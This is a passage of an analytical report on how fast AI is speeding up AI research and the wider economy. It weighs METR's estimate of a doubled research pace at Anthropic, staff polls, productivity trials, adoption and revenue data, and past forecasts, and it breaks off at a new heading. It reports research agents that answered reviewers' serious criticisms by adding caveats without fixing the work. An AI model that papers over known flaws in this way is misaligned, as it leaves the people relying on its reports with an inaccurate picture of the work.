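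Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", with people supervising. In September, it reported that the share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and a model might misjudge how much of a task another model did. According to Mowshowitz, Todd projected from this trend that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

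The index shows who does the work more reliably than how fast the work goes. If the 26% is a share of working time, Claude does its part instantly, and everyone else works at the old speed, research would go only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Any larger speedup would have to come partly from AI helping with the work that people still lead, which is roughly what Anthropic's researchers told METR.

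### What staff say about their own productivity

The largest figures come from asking employees. In February, researchers at Anthropic reported a median productivity gain of two times from Claude Opus 4.6, according to Todd, and the average for Mythos Preview was four times. By October, users of the best internal model said in informal Slack polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The Indian Express reports that this was double the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

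METR treats the October polls as very weak evidence because staff answered them with little effort, and because a gain in one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May 2026, METR had made similar criticisms of a survey in Anthropic's February risk report, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. Todd points to a METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI had helped them.

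An answer such as "four times" is also ambiguous. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets it strictly, to mean that the company would be indifferent between keeping its AI and giving it up for technical employees who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The post calls a gain that large very unlikely. An employee who answers a Slack poll may instead be thinking of the few tasks where AI helps most, or of work that nobody would have done without it.

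The formula from the previous section, in which progress grows with the square root of labour when compute is fixed, provides a rough check. Twelve times as much labour would make progress about 3.5 times as fast, which is above the top of METR's range. So either the staff exaggerate, or a shortage of chips wastes more of their extra effort than the formula assumes. The polls may still be useful for tracking change, because a rise from two to 12 in eight months suggests that each model helped more than the one before, provided staff interpreted the question the same way each time.

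Counts of code have a similar problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold rise in code per engineer "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity. The company says it doesn't reward employees for the number of lines they write. That removes one reason to inflate the count, but it doesn't make a line of code worth as much as it was in 2024.

### How reliable the doubling is

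METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 doesn't cover every possible error in the measurement. When METR varied its analysis choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration.

Including models from every developer gave one of the lower results, 1.4. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the recent rise is only a correction and 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are, which would make the comparison with other companies misleading. The second explanation is more favourable to 1.9, but the published results don't show which is right.

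The estimate also depends on the comparison period. METR says growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal rate was really 25% higher than the one METR used, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to about 1.5, and part of the apparent doubling would be a return to normal.

AECI also relies on tasks whose answers are easy to check. AI tends to improve fastest on these tasks, so the index may overstate how much overall progress has sped up. This objection affects what the doubling means more than whether it happened, because METR explicitly limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks. METR adds that its figure could be too low for future progress if AI takes over more research tasks and speeds up progress further.

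Redaction is the hardest problem for outsiders. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. METR was free to publish its top-level conclusions and to disclose when they depended on redacted material.

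The reliability of that verdict depends on METR's judgement. METR is an experienced evaluator, and Mowshowitz reports that its team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that the researchers found what they were hoping to find. But Anthropic chose what to show them, and two Anthropic employees helped collect and analyse the data. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its team disagreed on some points. A second team with the same access might have settled on 1.5, and the public couldn't tell which team was right.

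### Real research at OpenAI and Google

Ramez Naam's analysis covers some of the same months but suggests a different conclusion. He uses figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work, and argues that such work is much messier than any benchmark. He thinks evaluators end up choosing neat tasks, even within computer science, because they need tasks that a program can mark as a success or failure. He finds that the gap between real work and the forecasts is widening each month, as suggested by the slow growth in the length of OpenAI's research tasks from June to October.

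Naam's findings don't directly contradict METR's. METR studied only Anthropic, while Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because the company hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Anthropic may have sped up more than OpenAI. The two analyses also measure different things. AI can speed up research without taking on longer tasks if researchers hand over more of the short ones. OpenAI's agents doubled their success on two-to-four-hour tasks between March and October, and a researcher who can delegate many more of those tasks will get more done, even if AI still fails at week-long projects.

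Naam's evidence therefore counts more against the forecasts built on an acceleration of 1.7 than against the claim that progress has accelerated that much today. To replace human researchers, AI would have to handle long, poorly defined projects, and he finds slow progress on those tasks. If Anthropic published the same kind of data, readers could see whether its faster benchmark gains came with the ability to complete longer tasks in real research.

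### One jump or a continuing loop

Even a real doubling caused mostly by AI could be a single jump rather than the start of the feedback loop described in the previous section. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed that loop in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a note METR published on July 22, 2026. The note introduces a paper that models how AI might speed up AI research and whether the effect could become strong enough to sustain itself. It came out before METR's team started work at Anthropic, so it wasn't a response to the finding of a doubled pace.

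That finding can't settle the question, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose progress now runs at twice the old rate. The table divides further progress into blocks that would each have taken two years at the old rate, and shows how long a company would need for each one.

| What happens to the pace | First block | Second block | Third block |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays at twice the old rate | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
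| It rises to 3, 4 and then 5 times the old rate, one step per block | 9.7 months | 6.9 months | 5.4 months |
| It doubles with each block | 8.7 months | 4.3 months | 2.2 months |

In the first row, AI has sped up research only once. In the last, the blocks shrink so quickly that progress would accelerate without limit within a year and a half unless something stopped it. Over the first block, the average pace is 2, 2.5 or 2.8 times the old rate, depending on the row, and all three values fall within METR's confidence interval for the past year. With measurements no more precise than that, we couldn't distinguish the cases until the second or third block.

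METR looked for anything that might hold progress back and saw no evidence of a major limit over the next 12 months in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data. It concluded that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But this doesn't show that no limit exists, and METR said it wasn't confident in its current view of the possible limits, which had changed several times as it received more information.

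McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions. On the day of publication, he wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, covering how fast it is progressing and where it stands against its safety policy. The most useful analysis for assessing the 80% figure would break down the acceleration by cause. Only later models can show whether the pace is still rising. If the last row of the table is right, the third block would begin about 13 months after October 2026, so progress should be clearly distinguishable from a steady doubled pace by the end of 2027.

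## Do gains on tests carry over to work and the economy?

METR limited its finding of a doubled pace to well-specified tasks, and most paid work is vaguer. An employer who wants a better way to train new staff, for example, can't supply a program that scores the answer. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* points out that benchmarks can therefore overstate what AI does in practical use. They can also understate it, since a customer with a valuable problem may give a model far more time and money than a tester would.

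### Reliability and the cost of checking

A model's headline time horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time. Whether such a model is useful depends on how long people need to check its work. Suppose a person takes *h* hours to do a job and *r* hours to check a model's attempt, and does the whole job by hand if the attempt has failed. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, the average time per job is

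r + (1 − p) × h

The model saves time only if *r*, the time needed to check its work, is less than *p* × *h*, its success rate times the hours a person would take to do the job. For a four-hour job that takes half an hour to check, a model with a 50% success rate cuts the average to 2.5 hours, and one with an 80% success rate cuts it to 1.3. If checking takes two hours, the 50% model saves nothing, while the 80% model still saves 1.2 hours. This assumes that the checker catches every failure, since the loss from one missed error, such as a wrong figure in an accountant's work, may outweigh a month of savings.

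AI also reaches high reliability on tasks of a given length later than it reaches 50% reliability. The invented model from earlier has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of 48 minutes. If horizons double every four months, its 80% horizon will take 2.3 doublings, or about nine months, to reach four hours. On the same curve, its 99% horizon is just over a minute and needs 7.7 doublings, or about two and a half years. The curve may not keep its shape at such high success rates, and this is hard to check because it takes hundreds of attempts to tell 99% from 97%. But a bank that needs 99% reliability could reasonably find AI years behind the published trend, even if the trend is correct.

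### Trials and surveys of technical workers

In the best-known trial of AI at work, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR recruited 16 developers. They listed 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for five years on average, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. The trial is now mostly of historical interest because the tools are long out of date, but the gap between the developers' beliefs and the measured times is a reason to distrust later self-reports.

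METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. According to METR (2026), AI cut task time by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no change. METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers held back some tasks for that reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took.

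METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the missing tasks are the ones where developers expected AI to help most. That is likely, but developers' reluctance to work without AI shows only that they believe it helps, and the developers in the original trial believed that too.

In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students, about how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The two can differ because a researcher may use AI to quickly build an interactive dashboard that adds little to the project. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording. On one wording, the median estimate of the increase in value was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and the median forecast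 for March 2027 was 2.5 times.

These figures are much lower than the twelvefold gain in Anthropic's October staff polls, but they may still be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to reply. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The retrospective figure for March 2025 is also suspicious, because Becker and colleagues found that AI slowed developers down during a period that included that month, although those developers did different work from the survey respondents.

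METR also used records of coding sessions to estimate that seven of its own technical staff completed tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast with Claude Code in January 2026. METR (2026) treats this as a soft upper bound on the real gain, partly because people choose which tasks to give the tool.

### A company that tried to double its output

Company records make it possible to measure productivity without relying on workers' own estimates. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output per engineer, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before merging it.

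The company got there in ten months. Of the 802 developers in the records, 564 were active in at least three months. Among them, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this increase AI caused, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Starting to use AI raised it by only about 12%, and the rest of the gain came as developers used AI more. Two stricter methods gave gains of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues argue that those methods understate an effect that grows with use.

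There is little sign that people split their work into smaller pieces to meet the public target, as the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But the setting was unusually favourable, because the company put no limit on spending on AI tools and had many new projects. Output rose 44% in codebases started since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, and the smaller rise could be due to chance. He and his colleagues therefore regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

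Human reviewers couldn't keep up. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers covered much of the gap. The company didn't have to undo changes more often, which suggests that obvious faults didn't become more common, but some defects take years to cause trouble. In the formula above, the company kept *r* small by checking less, and the long-term effects aren't yet known.

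### From written code to software that people use

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. The table shows developers' activity after they adopted all three, as a multiple of what it would otherwise have been.

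| Stage | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

AI increased the amount of code 17-fold but the number of finished versions by only 30%. The company that He and colleagues studied doubled its pull requests, but if it followed the same pattern, the amount of software it delivered grew far less.

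Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with weak links, meaning the stages where people still do the work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simple version that gives the two equal weight,

output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *A* is the work AI supplies, *H* is human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling *A* raises output by 21%. Raising *A* without limit increases output by only 26%, because human effort hasn't changed. Faster code generation soon stops helping, and larger gains require AI to take over the human stages as well.

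The gains shrink again when software reaches its users. Since mid-2025, developers have added new apps faster on the Apple App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and somewhat faster on Google Play. Yet the total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen on any of these stores or on SourceForge, the fourth marketplace in the study. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or people need longer to find the good ones, and their data leave out software that companies build for internal use.

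### Agents that attempt open-ended research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Nobody had published the answers, so the agents couldn't look them up. For each question, the agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to chips for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the result as a conference reviewer would.

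The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' failures were mostly errors of judgement. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments and spent less than half of their model budget. When AI reviewers pointed out serious flaws, many of which the human experts also found, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

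Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Kapoor and his co-author Arvind Narayanan also wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, so the result suits their wider view, though they published the reviews so that others could judge. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since. Kirgis and colleagues raise the most important uncertainty themselves, which is that nobody outside the companies knows how much AI progress depends on open-ended research and how much comes from steadily improving a number that a computer can measure. If it comes mostly from improving such numbers, agents could greatly speed up AI development while still writing papers that deserve rejection.

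### How many firms use AI, and how many profit

Surveys put the share of firms using AI anywhere from about a tenth to nearly nine-tenths, mainly because they ask different questions of different firms. Even the US Census Bureau has used two different questions. The older one asked whether a firm had used AI "in producing goods and services" in the past two weeks. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated from the answers released in November 2025 that 11% of workers were at firms that had, one percentage point lower than before. The newer question asks about AI use in any capacity. The share of firms reporting such use rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok published in August 2026. Most of the gap between 11% and 22% comes from the different wording and from counting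 workers in one figure and firms in the other, so joining the two series would make it look as if adoption had doubled.

At the current pace of half a percentage point a month, it would take nearly five years for half of US firms to use AI in any capacity. This is a poor forecast, because new technologies often spread faster once they are familiar.

Higher figures come from narrower groups. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 small firms that had been through the bank's training programme. In August 2026, 86% said they used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their main operations.

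Large companies are adopting agents faster than they are profiting from them. In its August 2026 report *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey found that 40% of firms with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on earnings before interest and taxes stayed at 37%. Some benefits can fail to show up in profits, however, because if every competitor cuts its costs with the same tool, customers may get the gain as lower prices.

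### What customers pay the AI companies

The AI companies' sales are growing far faster than these surveys would suggest. Anthropic's figures are more reliable than the others because they come from the prospectus it filed with US regulators on October 26. Its revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) reports that about $11.56 billion of the first-half revenue came in the second quarter, when Anthropic made its first operating profit in the six quarters shown. Anthropic's net loss for the half-year was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was a non-cash charge caused by a rise in the company's valuation, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026).

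A widely quoted higher figure is less certain. Reuters, citing a single source, reported in August that Anthropic's annualised revenue (a recent period's sales scaled up to a year) had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Four times the second quarter's revenue is $46 billion, so $65 billion would require another large rise in July. The figure is blank in the October filing.

OpenAI's sales figures are also annualised. Its finance chief reported more than $20 billion for 2025. In late September 2026, Axios reported nearly $70 billion, citing unnamed sources, only weeks after other reports of more than $40 billion. Sales may have grown that fast, or the reports may have counted different things.

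If the highest figure for each company is right, the two together take in about $135 billion a year, less than 0.3% of the $50 trillion that Patel says the world pays in wages. By that measure, the world still barely uses AI for work, even though AI sales have multiplied within a year.

Revenue also measures what customers spend, not what they gain. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, about 20-fold, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. The spending may still be worth it, since $856 is small compared with an engineer's salary. But Anthropic's sales can therefore grow many times faster than its customers' output. Its sales are also concentrated, with five customers providing about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

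### Jobs and output

Economists have found clear signs of an effect on jobs mainly among young workers. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported no widespread displacement, but found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 84% of the small firms using AI said it hadn't changed the size of their workforce. These findings are compatible, because a firm that stops hiring beginners might truthfully say that it has dismissed nobody because of AI.

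The effect on output is harder to see. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) summarises a survey, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, of executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, 89% of executives said it had not affected productivity over the previous three years. The average productivity gain over that period was 0.29%. The executives expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three years, and a 0.7% fall in employment. Klement (2026) points out in *High hopes* that the past gain matches the economist Daron Acemoglu's pessimistic forecast of about 0.1% a year.

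The survey finished in January 2026, before companies had much experience with that year's new agents. The executives themselves used AI an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and 28% never used it, so some may not know what it has done for their staff. Still, a large effect on the whole firm should have shown up in sales per employee, which executives watch.

### Evidence that could separate the views

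The slow uptake fits the view of Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect institutions to adapt over decades. Dean Ball could accept the same figures, because the studies cover older models and he expects much better ones. LeCun and Marcus would expect AI to keep failing at work that is hard to check, as it did for Kirgis and colleagues. The Census figures are weak evidence against the view that AI will take over AI research, because a laboratory can use its own model without persuading cautious customers, and a feedback loop could start at a single company. Weak links inside the laboratories would be a more serious problem for that view.

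The timing of future gains could show whether better models or better use of them matters more. Demirer and colleagues find that the effects of AI tools follow the release dates of major models, which suggests that the models' capability was limiting developers. A study by He and colleagues finds that gains build up with use, which suggests that people and companies needed time to adapt. But they couldn't separate the effect of adaptation from that of better models, and when they tested for a made-up release in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. A company could test this by keeping some teams on an old model for a year. If those teams improved nearly as much as the others, adaptation would be the main limit.

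If AI starts to take over review, testing and product decisions, the number of software releases should begin to catch up with the number of commits, and McKinsey's 37% should rise within a year or two. Rapid gains of that kind across many industries would count against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. If much better models arrive and both releases and McKinsey's figure barely move, that would support their view and weaken the expectation that more capable AI soon raises economic output.

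Neither result would show whether AI is taking over research inside the laboratories. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. If the original authors start accepting the agents' papers while the Census share is still rising slowly, AI could be at a turning point in research but at an early stage in the economy. If the agents keep failing in the same way through 2027 but models improve faster and faster, open-ended judgement mattered less to AI progress than the sceptics thought.

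## How earlier forecasts compare with what happened

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts in October. He concluded that almost everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. In his account, the general public and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts) underestimated it most. AI experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were only a little too optimistic.

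Many of his figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since mid-2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores a separate survey of 421 people, recruited mainly through the AI Digest project's newsletter and social media posts. The table also includes forecasts from AI Impacts' survey of researchers, the AI 2027 scenario, the forecasting site Metaculus and some well-known individuals. All revenue figures are annualised.

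| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, median | 2023 | "Weakly general AI" around 2026 | By July 2026, the date had moved to August 2028 |
| Elon Musk | 2024 | AI smarter than any single human in 2025 | Mostly false |
| AI Impacts survey, median | December 2024 | AI solves a major open mathematics problem around 2054 | Several claims since September 2026, one with a computer-checked proof |
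| AI Digest survey, median | Start of 2025 | 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| AI Digest survey, median | Start of 2025 | 88% on the programming test SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025 | 80.9% |
| AI Digest survey, median | Start of 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together at $16 billion by the end of 2025 | $30.4 billion |
| Dario Amodei | March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | Just over 80% at Anthropic in May 2026 |
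| Todd | March 2025 | Most of the economy carries on as normal for a while | Little measurable effect so far |
| AI 2027 | April 2025 | Largest AI company at $38 billion in September 2026 | Anthropic at a reported $65 billion by the end of July |
| Todd | August 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LEAP experts, median | Late 2025 | 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | At least 33% within weeks |
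| LEAP superforecasters | 2025 or 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic together at $90 billion by the end of 2026 | About $105 billion by August, partly from unconfirmed reports |
| LEAP experts, superforecasters and public, medians | April to May 2026 | 80% time horizon of 3.4, 3.5 and 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours in May |

Several of these forecasts are for the end of 2026, so any review written before then is biased. A score that passes the forecast early shows that the forecast was too low, but no forecast can be called too high until the year is over. Todd's October count was therefore bound to lean more toward underestimates than a final count would, though some misses are large enough to leave little doubt that those forecasts were too low.

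### Why forecasts of test scores were too low

LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of difficult programming problems. The median LEAP expert expected the best score on its hard section to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Todd gives an even higher score, 53%, for the end of 2025. However, a reader of the institute's post pointed out that the hard section had only 15 problems at the time. On a set of that size, 14% is about two problems, 33% is five and 53% is eight. GPT-5.2 therefore reached the score expected for 2030 five years early by solving three more problems than the experts had forecast for 2026.

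The panel's forecasts of the 80% time horizon were closer than Todd's summary suggests. He writes that most people expected three hours by the end of 2026 and that AI reached that in April. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives separate medians for the public, experts and superforecasters. On May 8, METR added a result of three hours and six minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That was above the public's median but 18 minutes below the experts' and 24 minutes below the superforecasters'.

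The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, so the experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of December implies a doubling about every seven months. That is the rate METR first published in 2025, and the panel may have relied on it. At the faster rate of one doubling every four months, the horizon would reach about 6.4 hours, close to Todd's forecast of six. He says his earlier forecasts were too low largely because he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often settled halfway between the two trends, and the faster one continued.

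His ranking of the groups doesn't hold on this question either. Superforecasters expected slightly more progress by the end of 2026 than experts did. Their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

Todd's other mistake was to think in percentage points. Steady progress multiplies the odds of success, as in the formula behind Epoch's index. Five doublings of the odds take a score from 2% to 40%, and five more take it to 96%, but the first adds only two points. A forecaster who sees a model go from 2% to 4% in a few months may conclude that AI will take many years to master the test, when it has already made one of the ten doublings needed to reach 96%. Scores on FrontierMath rose from 2% before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 to 94% in September 2026, though Epoch corrected many of the problems in between.

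"Almost everyone" is too strong, though. The AI Digest respondents were nearly exact on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems. They were too low on computer use (a forecast of 60% against an actual 72.6%) and on cybersecurity competitions (62% against 82%), and too high on SWE-bench Verified. The respondents followed AI closely, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Expecting rapid progress helps in a year of rapid progress, so their accuracy in 2025 doesn't prove they are better forecasters in general.

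Forecasters have underestimated AI test scores before. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that participants in a 2022 tournament underestimated progress on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and that superforecasters' forecasts were especially low. An older analysis from the foundation Open Philanthropy found that Metaculus forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in compute and in the number of research papers. But Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which compared a 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers on 32 milestones with events up to the arrival of ChatGPT, judged the researchers' overall view of progress "just right".

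### Revenue grew faster still

The largest miss in the AI Digest survey was on revenue. Epoch AI suggests that the forecasts were too low partly because the survey form gave OpenAI's revenue for August 2024, which was out of date. But many respondents also expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew 4.8-fold. Tripling the correct end-of-2024 figure of $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion.

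Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. That total includes the $65 billion that Reuters reported for Anthropic. Anthropic's second-quarter sales imply $46 billion instead, which would lower the total to about $86 billion, just under the $90 billion that superforecasters expected by December. Their forecast was probably too low, but the claim that revenue had passed it by July depends on a number that Anthropic hasn't confirmed. Todd forecast $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026, and he concedes that this may be too high.

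### The mathematics results as a test

Forecasts about mathematics look the worst. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when AI would solve a major unsolved problem in mathematics. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. The examples included the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. In 2025, the median LEAP expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving one of these seven, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027 and a 60% chance by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027.

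Since September 2026, AI companies have announced results that would beat those dates by years or decades. Their proofs are at very different stages of checking:

- **Navier–Stokes.** OpenAI claimed in September that its model had solved this Millennium problem, about equations that describe the flow of fluids. Todd wrote on October 24 that the result wasn't formally validated yet and that this could take several years.
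- **The October batch.** OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, many of them with computer-checked proofs in Lean. OpenAI warned that results without such a proof could contain errors.
- **The Riemann hypothesis.** As described earlier, Levent Alpöge's November proof exists in full as Lean code, and the organisations behind Lean vouch for it.

The Riemann proof has the best support of the Millennium claims. A mistake in any of its 17 million lines is very unlikely once Lean has accepted it. Specialists still have to confirm that the final theorem is the Riemann hypothesis, but its statement is short enough for them to inspect. The Clay Institute's prize also requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

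If the Riemann proof stands, the event came about 28 years before the median date researchers gave AI Impacts. Marcus's objection that Alpöge guided the work is irrelevant to LEAP's forecast, because that question allowed for substantial help. The objection matters more for the AI Impacts median, but even if that question meant fully independent work, the difference would hardly explain an error that large.

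A single surprise is weaker evidence against a probability than against a definite prediction. If someone gives many unrelated events a 7% chance each, about one in 14 should happen, so Todd's 7% estimate could have been reasonable even though the event happened. But Todd himself calls it "woefully off" and says he had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and producing new mathematical insight.

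A few people expected much faster progress. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted in July 2025 that AI would make rapid advances in mathematics, and Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of graded forecasts, correctly marks that one false. But McLau's date was less than a year too early, a much smaller error than that of the median researcher, whose date was decades too late.

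### Predictions that ran ahead of events

The same collection grades Musk's claim about 2025 "mostly false", adding that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. It also records that the programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that by the end of 2025 his company would have AGI, which he defined as a program that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could. The company did not have such a program by then.

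Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. Fourteen months later, Claude wrote just over 80% of the code merged at Anthropic, where the share is probably unusually high. Todd suggests that whatever a company leader expects in six months will probably take six to 18. Amodei's forecast roughly fits this rule, since 18 months from his statement is September 2026. The rule works less well for Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any single human, because there is no agreed test for that.

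Anthropic's prediction of extremely powerful AI by early 2027 isn't due yet. In one post, Redwood Research expected that prediction to be clearly false by mid-2027, and expected that by early 2027 AI would succeed more often than not at tasks that take a skilled research engineer a full working day. Even this more cautious forecast may be slightly early, because OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026.

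Forecasters sometimes push their dates later. In 2023, the Metaculus median for "weakly general AI", a single system that can pass a fixed list of tests, was around 2026. By July 2026, it was August 2028. That is still earlier than the median of 2041 that Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave for the same question in 2020.

Most forecasters were right to expect little effect on jobs and output by now. Todd wrote in early 2025 that most of the economy would carry on much as normal for a while, and it has, apart from signs of weaker hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI. LEAP members slightly underestimated AI use. Most expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. AI Digest respondents overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and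 about 0.6% did.

Dwarkesh Patel has said of this split that models become more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect AGI soon, but more useful only at the slower rate predicted by people who expect it late. Epoch AI thinks the 2025 results largely support him, except possibly on revenue.

### How the AI 2027 authors graded their scenario

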